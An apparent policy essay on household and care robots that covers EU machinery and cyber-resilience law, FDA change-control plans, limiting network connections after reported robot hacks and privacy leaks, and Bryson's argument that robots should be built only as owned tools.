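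These requirements forbid only dangerous self-upgrading, so the maker has to know in advance which changes would be dangerous. A dangerous change could easily escape notice. The 25-second lift, for example, stays within the robot's task and its normal space, and it looks like an improvement.

Under the Regulation, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Private owners who modify a machine for their own use do not take on these duties. A robot cannot take them on either, because they pass only to a "natural or legal person". If a robot modifies itself, the original manufacturer would presumably have to answer for failing to prevent it.

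The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after they enter service, or also the far more common systems that stopped learning after training. Another Intertek piece, *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, favours a broad reading, under which even a pre-trained model may count if it adapts its behaviour during operation.

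In the preamble, the European Union exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that only carries out programmed functions. This does not settle whether a frozen neural network is exempt, because the network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its responses step by step.

For a ban on self-upgrading, the narrow reading makes more sense, because a frozen model remains the one that was tested. Makers would also have less reason to freeze their models if frozen and learning systems faced the same assessment. But the lawmakers singled out these systems partly because they are opaque and depend on data, and both are true of frozen models too.

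Makers of most machines may certify their own products, but when a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the notified body assesses only the embedded self-evolving system, not the whole machine.

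If the lifting robot learns when to stop because a patient's arm is trapped, that system needs an outside assessment, but none is required if the robot learns only to lift faster and a separate fixed device limits its force. The Regulation also excludes many household appliances, which would normally include robot vacuum cleaners. More specific EU law takes precedence where it covers the same risks, so a patient lift sold as a medical device would fall largely under other rules.

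The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed parts of the AI Act, also changed the law on machinery. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, says the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and still lists January 2027 as the start of the Machinery Regulation.

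Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls removing machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements "so concerning", because AI now performs safety functions that mechanical guards or people used to perform. EUROGIP replies, in effect, that lawmakers meant to reorganise the requirements rather than drop them, but concedes that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes. The criticism is weaker for self-upgrading than for other AI risks, because the amendment keeps the Machinery Regulation's limits on learning.

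A more immediate problem is that makers still don't know exactly which systems count as self-evolving. In their *Joint industry position*, industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the outside assessments until at least 24 months after its official guide had interpreted the rules, but the amendment did not grant this. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the Commission has published four chapters of the official guide, but that in October the drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that even a finished guide would not be binding. Makers can avoid most of the uncertainty by keeping machine learning out of the parts that protect people.

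### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more flexible system. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it first applies to sell a device that uses AI. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The agency issued final guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024. *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, suggests that the plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The current version of the guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

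A predetermined change control plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide whether they need one.

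A plan for the lifting robot might allow changes to the path and speed of the lift, up to a stated maximum and for patients between 45 and 120 kilograms, but no changes to grip force or the emergency stop. The method might require 1,000 lifts of a dummy with sensors in its skin, then a trial in three care homes where a nurse stands by with a stop button. The assessment of effects would weigh the staff time saved against the risk of frightening or bruising someone. Under this plan, the 25-second lift would probably have failed the dummy test within seven hours of lifting.

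An approved plan can bring learning closer to adjustment within fixed bounds. The robot or its maker may look for better movements, but a person has already decided how far they may differ from the old ones and what tests they must pass. This satisfies the ban if the robot cannot use a new movement until it passes those tests. Approving a speed range and letting the robot try out new movements on patients would not be enough.

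Robots are harder to retest than much medical software. A manufacturer can run a new version of a program that reads X-rays on thousands of old images with known diagnoses. Recordings of a robot lifting patients are much less useful, because they show how patients reacted to the old movement. A patient might stiffen or grab the bed rail in response to the new one. The manufacturer therefore needs dummies, simulations and supervised trials, all of which cost more than rerunning a program on stored images.

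Most robots also have no equivalent of the FDA to approve a plan. European law partly covers this, since a maker's risk assessment has to include the software updates the maker foresees, and a change the maker planned does not count as a substantial modification. For most machines, though, the maker both writes the plan and judges whether it is safe. Notified bodies could review the plans for robots that lift or restrain people, because a bad update could injure someone immediately. Reviewing the plans for floor cleaners would hardly be worth the expense.

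### Unfamiliar homes and faulty software

One objection to the ban is that robots unable to learn will fail in homes unlike those where their makers tested them. Every home has oddities, such as a drawer that sticks or a bed against the wrong wall, and no maker will issue an update for one person's drawer. But the ban allows a robot to map the room, choose among tested movements, and suggest changes that it makes only after a person approves them. A care robot could report that the sticking drawer opens when pulled from the left, and a relative or someone at the clinic could approve the change after watching the robot do it slowly once.

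Preventing robots from upgrading themselves still makes them somewhat less useful, and how much this matters depends on what happens when a robot fails. If a care robot cannot open a drawer, the person it cares for has to open it or ask for help. If a lifting robot cannot lift a patient safely, the patient has to wait for a nurse, which is unpleasant but better than letting the robot experiment. The loss matters more where no human help is available. A robot working alone in a collapsed building may have to improvise, and its operators might reasonably approve a much wider range of changes before they send it in.

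Another objection is that software that can't be changed keeps its faults. Every large program has errors, and attackers may find a weakness years after the sale. That is a strong argument against banning all changes, but a ban on self-upgrading still permits any update that a responsible person has approved. If the faster lift turns out to damage patients' skin, the maker can withdraw it from every robot. However, attackers may also try to use the channel that delivers updates.

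Updates that need approval take longer than ones a robot makes itself, and the delay can cause harm. A robot that detects a fault in its weight sensor should not have to wait for permission to stop lifting patients. The rule could therefore let a robot give up an ability at once but require approval before it gains or regains one. A robot that is already lifting a patient would still have to lower them before giving up the ability, or it would leave them in the air.

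A care home manager who accepts forty updates a month without reviewing them isn't really overseeing the robot. Whoever approves a change should see what it alters and how the maker tested it, and should be able to restore the previous version. Most private owners can't be expected to do this, so the maker will usually have to test and approve updates for household robots. If the maker goes out of business, the robot will keep its faults unless another company takes over the updates.

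## Avoiding needless network connections

Household robots usually get updates over the internet, which attackers can also use to reach them. Applying the rule against needless connections means working out which ones a robot's tasks require.

### Which task fails without the link?

A designer can test whether a network link is needed by listing the robot's tasks and checking which ones fail without it. If none fail, the link is needless. The older man's care robot can dispense tablets and pick up dropped spectacles without a network, but it needs a link to send his pulse to the clinic. The test also limits what the link may carry, because sending a few numbers to one clinic does not require a general internet connection that could also carry video.

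A maker can get around the test by designing a robot to depend on a connection it doesn't need. For example, if the software that plans a vacuum cleaner's route runs on the maker's servers, cleaning fails without the connection, even though cleaning a floor doesn't require the internet. It is therefore also worth checking whether the robot could do the task with onboard software, at a price buyers would accept. A maker can also add a task that does need the connection, such as letting the owner watch the living room from work. Testing each task separately deals with this, because a buyer who only wants clean floors can then leave the camera's connection off.

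| Robot | Works without a link | Fails without a link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | Mapping, cleaning, returning to the charger | Starting it from work, watching through its camera | Needless for cleaning |
| Talking toy | Recorded phrases | Open-ended conversation, if the language model runs elsewhere | Depends on what the toy is for |
| Household humanoid | Walking, fetching and chores it has learned, if its models run on board | Help from a remote operator, today's weather | Needed for some tasks, some of the time |

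A robot vacuum cleaner can easily do without an internet connection. Setting its schedule from a phone requires a link between the phone and the robot, but no data has to leave the house. Avoiding a connection is harder for a toy that answers whatever a child asks, because it needs a language model and a cheap toy may not have a computer that can run a good one. Parents may still decide that they would prefer a doll that doesn't hold conversations.

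A household humanoid has so many tasks that almost any network connection will serve one of them. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a video from the company 1X in which the detached head of its humanoid, NEO, turns on the television and starts *The Lord of the Rings* when asked to pick a film. Some employees already use such heads to run their whole homes. Folding towels requires none of these connections, and an intruder who took over the robot could also use every device it controls. The rule against needless connections therefore works much better for a robot with few tasks.

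### Outsiders at the controls

Australia's ABC News reported in October 2024 that strangers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities that May. They shouted racist abuse at a family in Minnesota through one robot's speaker and used another to chase a dog around a house in Los Angeles. They could also watch through the cameras. Ecovacs said it had found no breach of its own systems and promised owners a security update in November. Researchers had warned the company about weaknesses in its robots months before the attacks.

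The Verge reported in February 2026 that a man trying to steer his own DJI vacuum cleaner with a games controller had accidentally gained access to about 7,000 others around the world. He could access live video, sound from the microphones and floor plans of people's homes. DJI said it had discovered the fault itself in January and fixed it with two updates in February.

Both companies' robots could have cleaned floors without sending pictures anywhere. The harm was limited because the robots were weak wheeled discs, which can do little more than frighten a dog. According to 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, NEO can lift 154 pounds (70 kilograms) and run at 6.2 metres per second. An intruder who took control of it could injure someone.

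Professional robots are not reliably better protected. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the Spanish cybersecurity centre INCIBE-CERT disclosed several significant weaknesses in a four-legged robot that military forces use for reconnaissance and guarding perimeters. The survey compares six major platforms and finds large differences between them, with Boston Dynamics' Spot widely treated as the benchmark. A specialist buyer may be able to tell which robots are well protected, but someone choosing a vacuum cleaner can't, which is a good reason to leave out the network connection.

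### Recordings that leave the home

My Friend Cayla was a talking doll that answered children's questions by searching the internet through a phone. In February 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency banned it as a concealed surveillance device. A stranger nearby could listen to a child through the doll, or talk to the child, without anyone noticing. The agency told parents to destroy the doll but did not intend to pursue them. The distributor, Vivid, had earlier said that known hacks were isolated cases carried out by specialists and that it could upgrade the app.

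Under German law, the disguise was a problem as well as the microphone, because a child has no reason to suspect a doll. Misplaced empathy makes this worse, because many children, like those who met Robovie, would trust a robot with a secret. Bryson warns that private information may accidentally end up in a public cloud, or in a supposedly private one that hackers can enter.

Recordings can also leak without hackers. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that contract workers, hired to label pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba to help train its software, had shared some of them in online groups. One showed a woman on a toilet. iRobot ended its work with the contractor and said that the robots were special development models whose users had agreed to the recording. Those users had presumably not agreed to have the pictures posted online.

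The G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, is the best-documented case of a humanoid robot sending data to its maker. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that it sent data from its sensors and software to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They argue that this violates European data protection law. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer report on the same robot, traced the servers to China and found that transmission began within seconds of start-up.

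How serious this is depends partly on what data is sent. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* lists joint positions, battery status and motion data, which many companies collect to find faults, but also recurrent audio capture, which is far more intimate when the robot is in a living room. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, and the paper recommends defences based on the company's own AI tool. Independent tests are therefore desirable, although the measurements are specific enough for others to repeat. The paper also called the G1's security architecture the most mature the team had seen in a commercial robot. Encryption protects data on its way to the maker, but it doesn't help an owner who didn't want the data sent.

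### Trouble that spreads between robots

A link can also carry an attack from one robot to another. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in September 2025 that Makris and Finisterre had found a flaw in several Unitree models that would let one infected robot infect others within wireless range. They went public after Unitree stopped answering them. At the end of that month, the company acknowledged security problems and said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them to customers.

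Robots that look very different can have the same weakness. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* notes that Unitree's humanoid G1 shares software and cloud services with the company's four-legged Go2 and B2, so flaws in the G1 also matter to owners of the four-legged robots. Short-range links need the same scrutiny as internet connections, because a neighbour's machine can still infect a robot that has no internet access.

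Faults can spread without an attacker. In July 2024, an update that the security company CrowdStrike sent through its normal channel crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A similar crash could be more dangerous in a robot, which might be carrying a pan or halfway down the stairs.

An infected robot may also attack systems other than robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues showed that an AI agent running on the G1 could prepare an attack on other systems, including the maker's cloud service. They did not show this happening in a home, but a household robot is often on the same network as the family's computers, so its connection puts them at risk too.

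### Dependence on the maker's servers

The German company Vorwerk closed its robot-vacuum subsidiary Neato in 2023 and promised to keep the online service running for at least five years. In October 2025 it told owners that the service would end early. They would lose the app and its schedules, but their vacuums would still clean at the press of a button, because cleaning did not need a network connection.

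Neato's customers were fairly lucky, because a robot whose essential functions run on its maker's servers may stop working entirely when the company fails. Owners of the children's robot Moxie feared this when its maker closed. Even a famous brand can go bankrupt, as iRobot showed when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, though it said its app would continue to work.

Dependence on a company's servers also gives a solvent company leverage over owners. It can start charging a subscription for a function that buyers already have, or withdraw the function from anyone who refuses new terms. Owners whose robots work offline can refuse without losing the function.

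### NEO and its remote operators

1X's humanoid NEO is the clearest example of a household robot that may need a person at the other end of its network connection. 1X opened pre-orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Customers booked 10,000 robots within five days, according to the company's *NEO Factory* (2026). In April 2026, most new robots were going to 1X's own staff for home testing. Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November, though 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had promised deliveries to homes this year.

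*NEO Home Robot*, the launch announcement by Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), explains that owners can book a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it does not know. The Expert sees and hears through the robot's cameras and microphones. The robot's ears light up blue while this happens, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

How often NEO will need this help is unclear. Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of ‘Robotics Slop’* reports that a person controlled everything the robot did when a *Wall Street Journal* reviewer tried it in October 2025. The robot took two minutes to fold one shirt. The software has had a year to improve since then, and 1X described NEO as working "autonomously by default" in November 2026. But Notebookcheck reports that the company had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.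 Without such a list, a buyer cannot tell which chores would fail if the link were cut.

1X makes fairly specific public promises about access. Gizmodo quotes its website, which describes the Experts as "1X employees physically present in the USA". Owners can block certain rooms and blur faces, and The Jerusalem Post adds that an app lets them decide when an operator may take control. AiNews' *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches*, which was written with help from ChatGPT and is therefore a weaker source, reports that owners must consent to each session. It also quotes 1X's FAQ, in which the company promises not to sell the data or build profiles of owners, and lets them opt out of helping to improve NEO.

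Børnich gave a different impression in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. He said that 1X needs customers' data to improve NEO, and that if you buy one in 2026, you do so "because you're okay with that social contract". Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes Børnich's view of privacy as a sliding scale, on which NEO works better the more data its owner gives up. Owners may therefore be free to opt out but get a less useful robot for the same $20,000.

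The documents that customers accept when they pay the $200 deposit contain much less. 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025) do not mention cameras, operators or remote access. Customers who accept them also consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which dates from the day before the launch. The policy covers matters such as payment details, website cookies and job applicants, but has no section on what the robot sees and hears. The terms of sale may fill this gap, but customers receive those only when they buy. They can cancel for a full refund until 14 days after 1X invites them to order.

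The pre-order terms also describe information on the website as a general illustration and not a warranty. Read literally, this would include the privacy promises, although consumer law may not let a company disclaim them so easily. Buyers would be much safer if the terms of sale repeated those promises.

The owner's consent does not cover everybody in the house. A visiting child or a cleaner may not know that blue ears mean somebody is watching. A shutter over the cameras would be easier to understand, and it would work even if an intruder controlled the ear lights. NEO has 5G as well as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so switching off the home's Wi-Fi would not necessarily disconnect it. A single switch that cuts the power to all three radios would disconnect it.

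Remote operation also weakens the rule on skills. Even if the robot's own software can do little more than open doors and fetch things, a human operator can use the robot to search a drawer or read a letter on the table. The owner can also pilot NEO from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset, and could use it to check that the stove is off or to follow a partner from room to room. Privacy settings that the owner controls do not protect other people from the owner. By the test, the Expert's link is justified during a chore that needs an Expert and should be closed otherwise.

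### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. It covers products whose intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network, including nearly every robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any weakness that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and more details within 72, and inform affected users. The attacks on Ecovacs vacuums happened in May 2024, but most owners could not have read about them until October.

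Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable weaknesses, set them up securely by default, and protect them against unauthorised access. They must also provide free security updates for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. 1X plans to expand beyond the United States from 2027, so NEO may become subject to these rules soon after it reaches Europe.

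Most makers can assess their own products under the Act. Internet-connected toys that talk or film are on a stricter list, and their makers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply recognised European standards. That list would include a new Cayla but not an ordinary robot vacuum. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, so it would not cover the care robot if regulators classed it as one.

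The Act does more to make connections secure than to remove them, although two of its requirements come close to a ban on needless ones. Makers must limit the points at which an attacker could get in, including external interfaces, and may process only the data that the product's intended purpose requires. But the maker decides that purpose, so a company that advertises a vacuum cleaner as a way to check on pets can justify a camera link that cleaning does not need.

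### Remote models and life-saving alarms

The best argument for a permanent link is that the most capable language and skill models run in data centres. A robot that uses their computing power can be cheaper and lighter, and it can switch to a better model as soon as one appears. If it has to run its models on board, it may understand less of what its owner wants, which can itself be dangerous.

Robots can now do much of this work on board, however. Google DeepMind has a robot model small enough to run on the machine, and 1X says the Nvidia computer built into its NEO humanoid handles perception, reasoning and safety-critical functions "without heavy cloud computing". This takes a lot of energy. Nvidia rates the computer at up to 130 watts, more than half of the robot's average use of about 210 watts, based on an 842 watt-hour battery that lasts four hours. Such a computer is reasonable in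 a $20,000 humanoid but would be hard to justify in a $50 toy.

Even a robot that needs a remote model can send it less data. The toy could wait until the child presses a button, convert the question to text on the device, and send only the text. The maker would then receive "why is the sky blue?" without the child's voice or the parents' argument in the background. This would reduce the exposure of private information but not eliminate it, because a child can still tell the toy a secret.

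A link for monitoring, by contrast, passes the test easily because it can save a life. If the man with the care robot falls and cannot reach the telephone, an alarm may bring help within minutes instead of the next morning. The link does not have to carry continuous video, because the robot can detect the fall itself and send an alarm. It could add a picture only if the man had agreed beforehand.

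Unlike most household robots, this one should keep its connection on by default, because the clinic needs to know if the alarm has stopped working. The robot should send a short signal every few minutes to confirm that it is still running, but the signal need not contain anything about the man. On-board detection will miss some falls that a nurse watching a video would have noticed, so a person at high risk might reasonably choose the video. Boden and colleagues ask designers to balance medical benefit against privacy in this kind of case, and the man should have a say in that decision.

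### Staying offline and staying repaired

The strongest objection to keeping a robot offline is that it can't receive repairs over a network. Some faults matter only if an attacker can reach the robot, and disconnecting it makes most of these harmless. Others, such as an overheating battery, endanger the owner even when the robot is offline. An offline robot therefore needs fewer repairs than a connected one, but it still needs some of the most urgent ones.

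Makers can deliver repairs without the internet by posting a memory card or sending a technician. They can also write to owners about a recall, if they know who the owners are. But many people will not get round to installing anything themselves.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 robots have a fault that injures one owner in 1,000 each year. If manual updates reach 40% of the robots, the remaining 6,000 will injure six people a year. If automatic updates reach 95%, the remaining 500 will injure one person every two years, or 5.5 fewer people a year. Suppose also that automatic updates need a permanent link, and that an attacker who used it to take over every robot would injure 100 people. The link would then do more harm than good if the chance of such an attack were above 5.5% a year. Nobody knows the true chance, and the result would also depend on how strong the robots are.

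Automatic updates do not need a permanent link. The robot could keep its radios off and switch one on once a week, while it is charging and its motors are off. It would contact a single address, download any new version and disconnect before installing it. If each session lasted ten minutes, the robot would be online for less than nine hours a year, about 0.1% of the time. Between sessions, a stranger could not use the link to watch the living room. But someone who had taken over the update server could wait for the robot to connect, so the risk would fall by less than 99.9%.

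The robot also has to check that the update is genuine. The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key stored inside it. If somebody alters the file on the way, the check fails and the robot refuses the update. It should also refuse old versions that arrive over the network, since these may be genuine but contain faults that attackers already know about. Someone responsible for the robot can still restore an earlier version at the machine itself.

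A signature proves who sent an update but doesn't show that the update works. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, came from CrowdStrike itself. This is another reason to release updates to a few robots first, although makers may have to shorten the wait before updating the rest when attackers are already exploiting a weakness.

The update channel should also carry only updates. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* reports that on the G1, the program that manages updates also receives commands. An owner who accepts such a link to get repairs also gives the maker a way to direct the robot. The Cyber Resilience Act calls for makers to separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, so the owner of a floor cleaner could accept a repair without also getting a conversational personality. The Act makes automatic security updates the default where appropriate, with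 a simple way to opt out, and a weekly link is compatible with this.

A robot that has missed its updates for months should warn its owner but normally keep working. If it shut down, it would depend on the maker's servers again, and the maker's bankruptcy would disable every robot it had sold. An exception makes sense for tasks that could seriously injure someone, so the robot should stop lifting patients, as it would with a faulty weight sensor, but can go on doing its other jobs.

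The right arrangement depends on the machine. A simple floor cleaner with no radio may run for ten years without an update, and most of its faults can do no worse than leave the floor dirty. The care robot has to stay connected to the clinic, so it needs the quickest repairs, and the clinic should know who will provide them before the robot enters the man's flat.

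## The argument that robots should be built only as tools

The tool view holds that people should build, sell and treat robots as owned instruments for human ends. Much of its persuasive force comes from the moral difference between owning a machine and owning a person. The care robot belongs to the man, his daughter or the clinic, and nobody objects because it is only a wheeled machine that dispenses tablets. If it were a person, owning it would be a serious wrong. Bryson is the best-known defender of the tool view, and her argument is mainly about which robots people should build.

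### Robots as property

The argument has three premises. First, people manufacture robots, and somebody owns whatever people manufacture. Second, it is wrong to own a person. Third, the makers of a robot choose whether it has the traits that would make it a person. If all three premises are true, makers must not build robots with those traits.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that servants are useful, provided that having them dehumanises nobody, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. It is right for people to own robots, but wrong to let them think that their robots are persons. Bryson later clarified that makers should leave person-like traits out of robots because robots will have the status of property anyway. The claim is not that person-like robots exist and deserve a lower legal status. A robot that suffers might be feasible, but building one would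 be as unethical as putting faulty brakes on a car.

The third premise separates robots from children and animals. We did not choose what children are like, so we can ask only how they deserve to be treated, whereas we can also change what robots are like. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". Bryson assumes that a moral system should be coherent and should disturb existing norms as little as possible, which favours machines that fit existing property law over machines that would force us to rewrite it. Bryson is more confident that makers can avoid building moral patients than that they should, and calls the second claim open to debate.

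A moral patient need not be a person. A dog is a moral patient because its interests count for its own sake, yet most people think it acceptable to own a dog if they treat it well. The premise about ownership therefore rules out a robot with a mind like ours, but not obviously one that feels about as much as a dog. The comparison with faulty brakes fits this case better, because a maker has no good reason to add a capacity for suffering to a machine that works without it.

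### What "slave" means in the title

Bryson defines the slaves in the chapter's title as "servants you own", and explicitly not as people you own. The model is domestic staff, which about 30% of households had in one set of British villages between 1574 and 1821. Human servants have their own goals, so they are easy to frustrate and exploit, but a robot need not have any goals except those its makers and owner give it. Bryson suggests that readers who dislike the idea of any servant think of the robot as an extension of its owner's mind.

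Even critics who share Bryson's priorities object to the word "slave". In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) agree that human welfare should come first. Bryson had asked whether dehumanisation is wrong only when its target is human. Birhane and van Dijk reply that a robot cannot be dehumanised, and that anyone who speaks of enslaving a machine must first imagine it as human.

Bryson has since stopped using the line in talks. Bryson had assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, so the word "slave" would signal that robots are not human. Instead, it reminded people of the history of human slavery. In a 2021 note, Bryson concedes that the metaphor may now seem insane and explains that electrical engineers commonly used "master" and "slave" as technical terms.

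In *Pandora's box*, an editorial in the journal *Industrial Robot*, Loughlin (2007) considers how anyone could punish a robot for breaking a law. Loughlin argues that prison would mean nothing to a robot unless it had feelings and wanted freedom. But it would be hard to justify treating such a robot as less than human, and robots with feelings that we treated as second-class citizens would be slaves. Loughlin says Britain abolished slavery in 1807, but the Act of that year ended only the slave trade.

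Bryson would agree about such machines. In Bryson's view, the artificial people in the play *Rossum's Universal Robots* and the film *Blade Runner* are modified clones, not robots. They would inherit the distress that apes evolved to feel when others dominate them, and owning them would be wrong.

### Backed-up minds and mass-produced bodies

Bryson wants nobody to hesitate over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building. The makers should therefore continuously back up the robot's memories off site over a wireless network, and give it a mass-produced body that is easy to replace. If the care robot burned with the flat, the clinic could load its memories, including how the man likes to take his tablets, into a replacement cabinet. The new robot would need some retraining to find its way around a new home.

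The chapter also asks makers to avoid human-like bodies where they can. Owners should be able to inspect the robot's program as well as talk to it, so that they think of it less as a human. Bryson does not expect to stop anyone naming or petting a robot. Some people talk to their plants, but the habit stays harmless partly because their neighbours and relatives know that plants do not understand.

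A backup may make a robot's death less serious, but it does not prevent pain. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a being that splits into five nearly identical ones, each with all its memories. If one of the five dies ten minutes later, this seems less of a tragedy than the death of a being that never split. But a robot that could suffer would still suffer in the fire, however good its backup. Bryson's design works only because the robot has no feelings, and its main benefit is to stop people risking death for a machine.

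Continuous wireless backup also conflicts with the rule against needless connections. The robot does not need it to dispense tablets, and it would send a continuous record of the man's home life to somebody else's computer. A weekly encrypted backup, made while the robot is briefly connected to collect its updates, would work nearly as well. The man would lose at most a few days of the robot's memories, so he would have little reason to run into a fire to save them.

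### Time, money and blame

Bryson separately argues that people who treat robots as persons waste resources on them and blame them for what humans have done. This argument would hold even if no robot could ever be a person.

Bryson would judge a robot's effect on an individual by adding up the time and money that person gives to it, asking what they give up in exchange, and comparing the benefits with the losses to everyone affected. Bryson accepts that some people might gain from becoming too attached to a robot, just as isolated older people are healthier with a dog. The worry is that humans have a limited capacity for relationships, and that radio, television and computer games already use up much of it. Bryson offers this as a likely explanation for the decline of community life that the political scientist Robert Putnam documented, after Putnam's own first explanation had failed. This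 is a reasonable guess, but it isn't evidence that robots will also weaken community life.

The argument about blame is stronger. When Bryson wrote the chapter, some robotics researchers were suggesting that robots might make more ethical decisions on the battlefield than soldiers do. Bryson accepts software that helps people decide but objects to saying that the software decides. Saying so would let commanders escape blame, as they could by treating the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq as the work of a few bad privates. A gun that moves by itself is more dangerous than a dishwasher, but it is no more morally responsible for what it does.

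Another of Bryson's examples is less convincing. A train skips its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or to get the passengers to the airport by taxi. The problem does not arise from passengers mistaking the ticket machine for a person. Companies can use automation to avoid responsibility however plain the machine looks, and the remedy is to require the operator to have somebody answer the telephone.

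### Could the law end ownership?

Parents make their children but do not own them, so making something does not always mean owning it. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a fully human-like mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner would prefer to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests, and the owner replies that it should be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this owner to a couple who painlessly kill their nine-year-old son because they want to buy a boat. They argue that the makers of such a robot would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they brought it into existence and chose what it would be like. In their view, giving the robot a lower moral status because it is legally property would be about as odious as human slavery.

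A parliament could therefore free such robots, and Bryson's first premise would no longer hold. Bryson answers that ownership of manufactured things is a political and economic reality. This is a prediction about societies, not a necessary truth, but history supports it. Neely (2012), in *Machines and the Moral Community*, expects the financial pressure against recognising machines to rival the pressure in the Confederate South against recognising African Americans as full persons.

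Neely nevertheless concludes, unlike Bryson, that we should grant machines moral standing when in doubt, because a being wrongly denied it loses far more than an owner wrongly deprived of property. Bryson points out that this generosity also has drawbacks, including the wasted resources and misplaced blame described above. It is also safer not to create beings that could be wronged than to create them and hope that the law will come to protect them.

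Lawmakers could declare in advance that nobody owns a robot that passes an agreed test for personhood. This would answer the objection to owning persons, if anyone could devise the test. Most companies would also lose their reason to build such a robot, because they could not sell it, so the practical result might be close to what Bryson wants.

### Traits that nobody meant to build

The premise that makers choose a robot's traits is the most vulnerable of the three. Bryson argues that a robot cannot mind frustration unless its makers program it to find frustration distressing. They can instead have it treat an unmet goal as a planning problem. A robot could also detect abuse, report it and avoid the abuser until its owner knows, all without suffering. As evidence, Bryson says that engineers have already built many AI systems that act on their own initiative, none of which suffers, and chess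 programs that beat people without aspiring to world domination.

Some traits may nevertheless emerge unplanned. Bryson replies that unexpected effects do not reduce the designers' responsibility, and that courts take the same view. This settles who is to blame but not how to prevent the harm, because a maker can be fully responsible for a trait without knowing that the robot has it.

Nobody has a reliable test for whether a robot can suffer. Engineers might train a robot to keep its arm from overheating by penalising it whenever the temperature rises. To them the penalty is a number, but whether a complex enough system would feel something when that number changes depends on which theory of consciousness is right. According to Schwitzgebel and Garza, the serious options range from the view that everything in the universe is conscious to the view that only mature humans are, and only in their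 more reflective moments. Bryson's claim that no present system suffers is plausible, but it rests on an assumption about which theory is right.

A related theory is that engineers cannot build the intelligence they want without copying biology closely, including pain and the struggle for status. Bryson sees no evidence for this. If somebody demonstrated it, Bryson would want society to stop, take advice, and decide through research and legislation how much to permit. That is a sensible plan if people notice in time.

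The objection is weak for a tablet dispenser and much stronger for a general-purpose robot trained on enormous amounts of data. Schwitzgebel and Garza interpret Bryson as recommending that we build only robots too simple to deserve moral concern. If so, two of the other design rules support the tool view. A robot with a short task list needs less of a mind, and one that cannot upgrade itself is less likely to acquire new traits after its makers have examined it.

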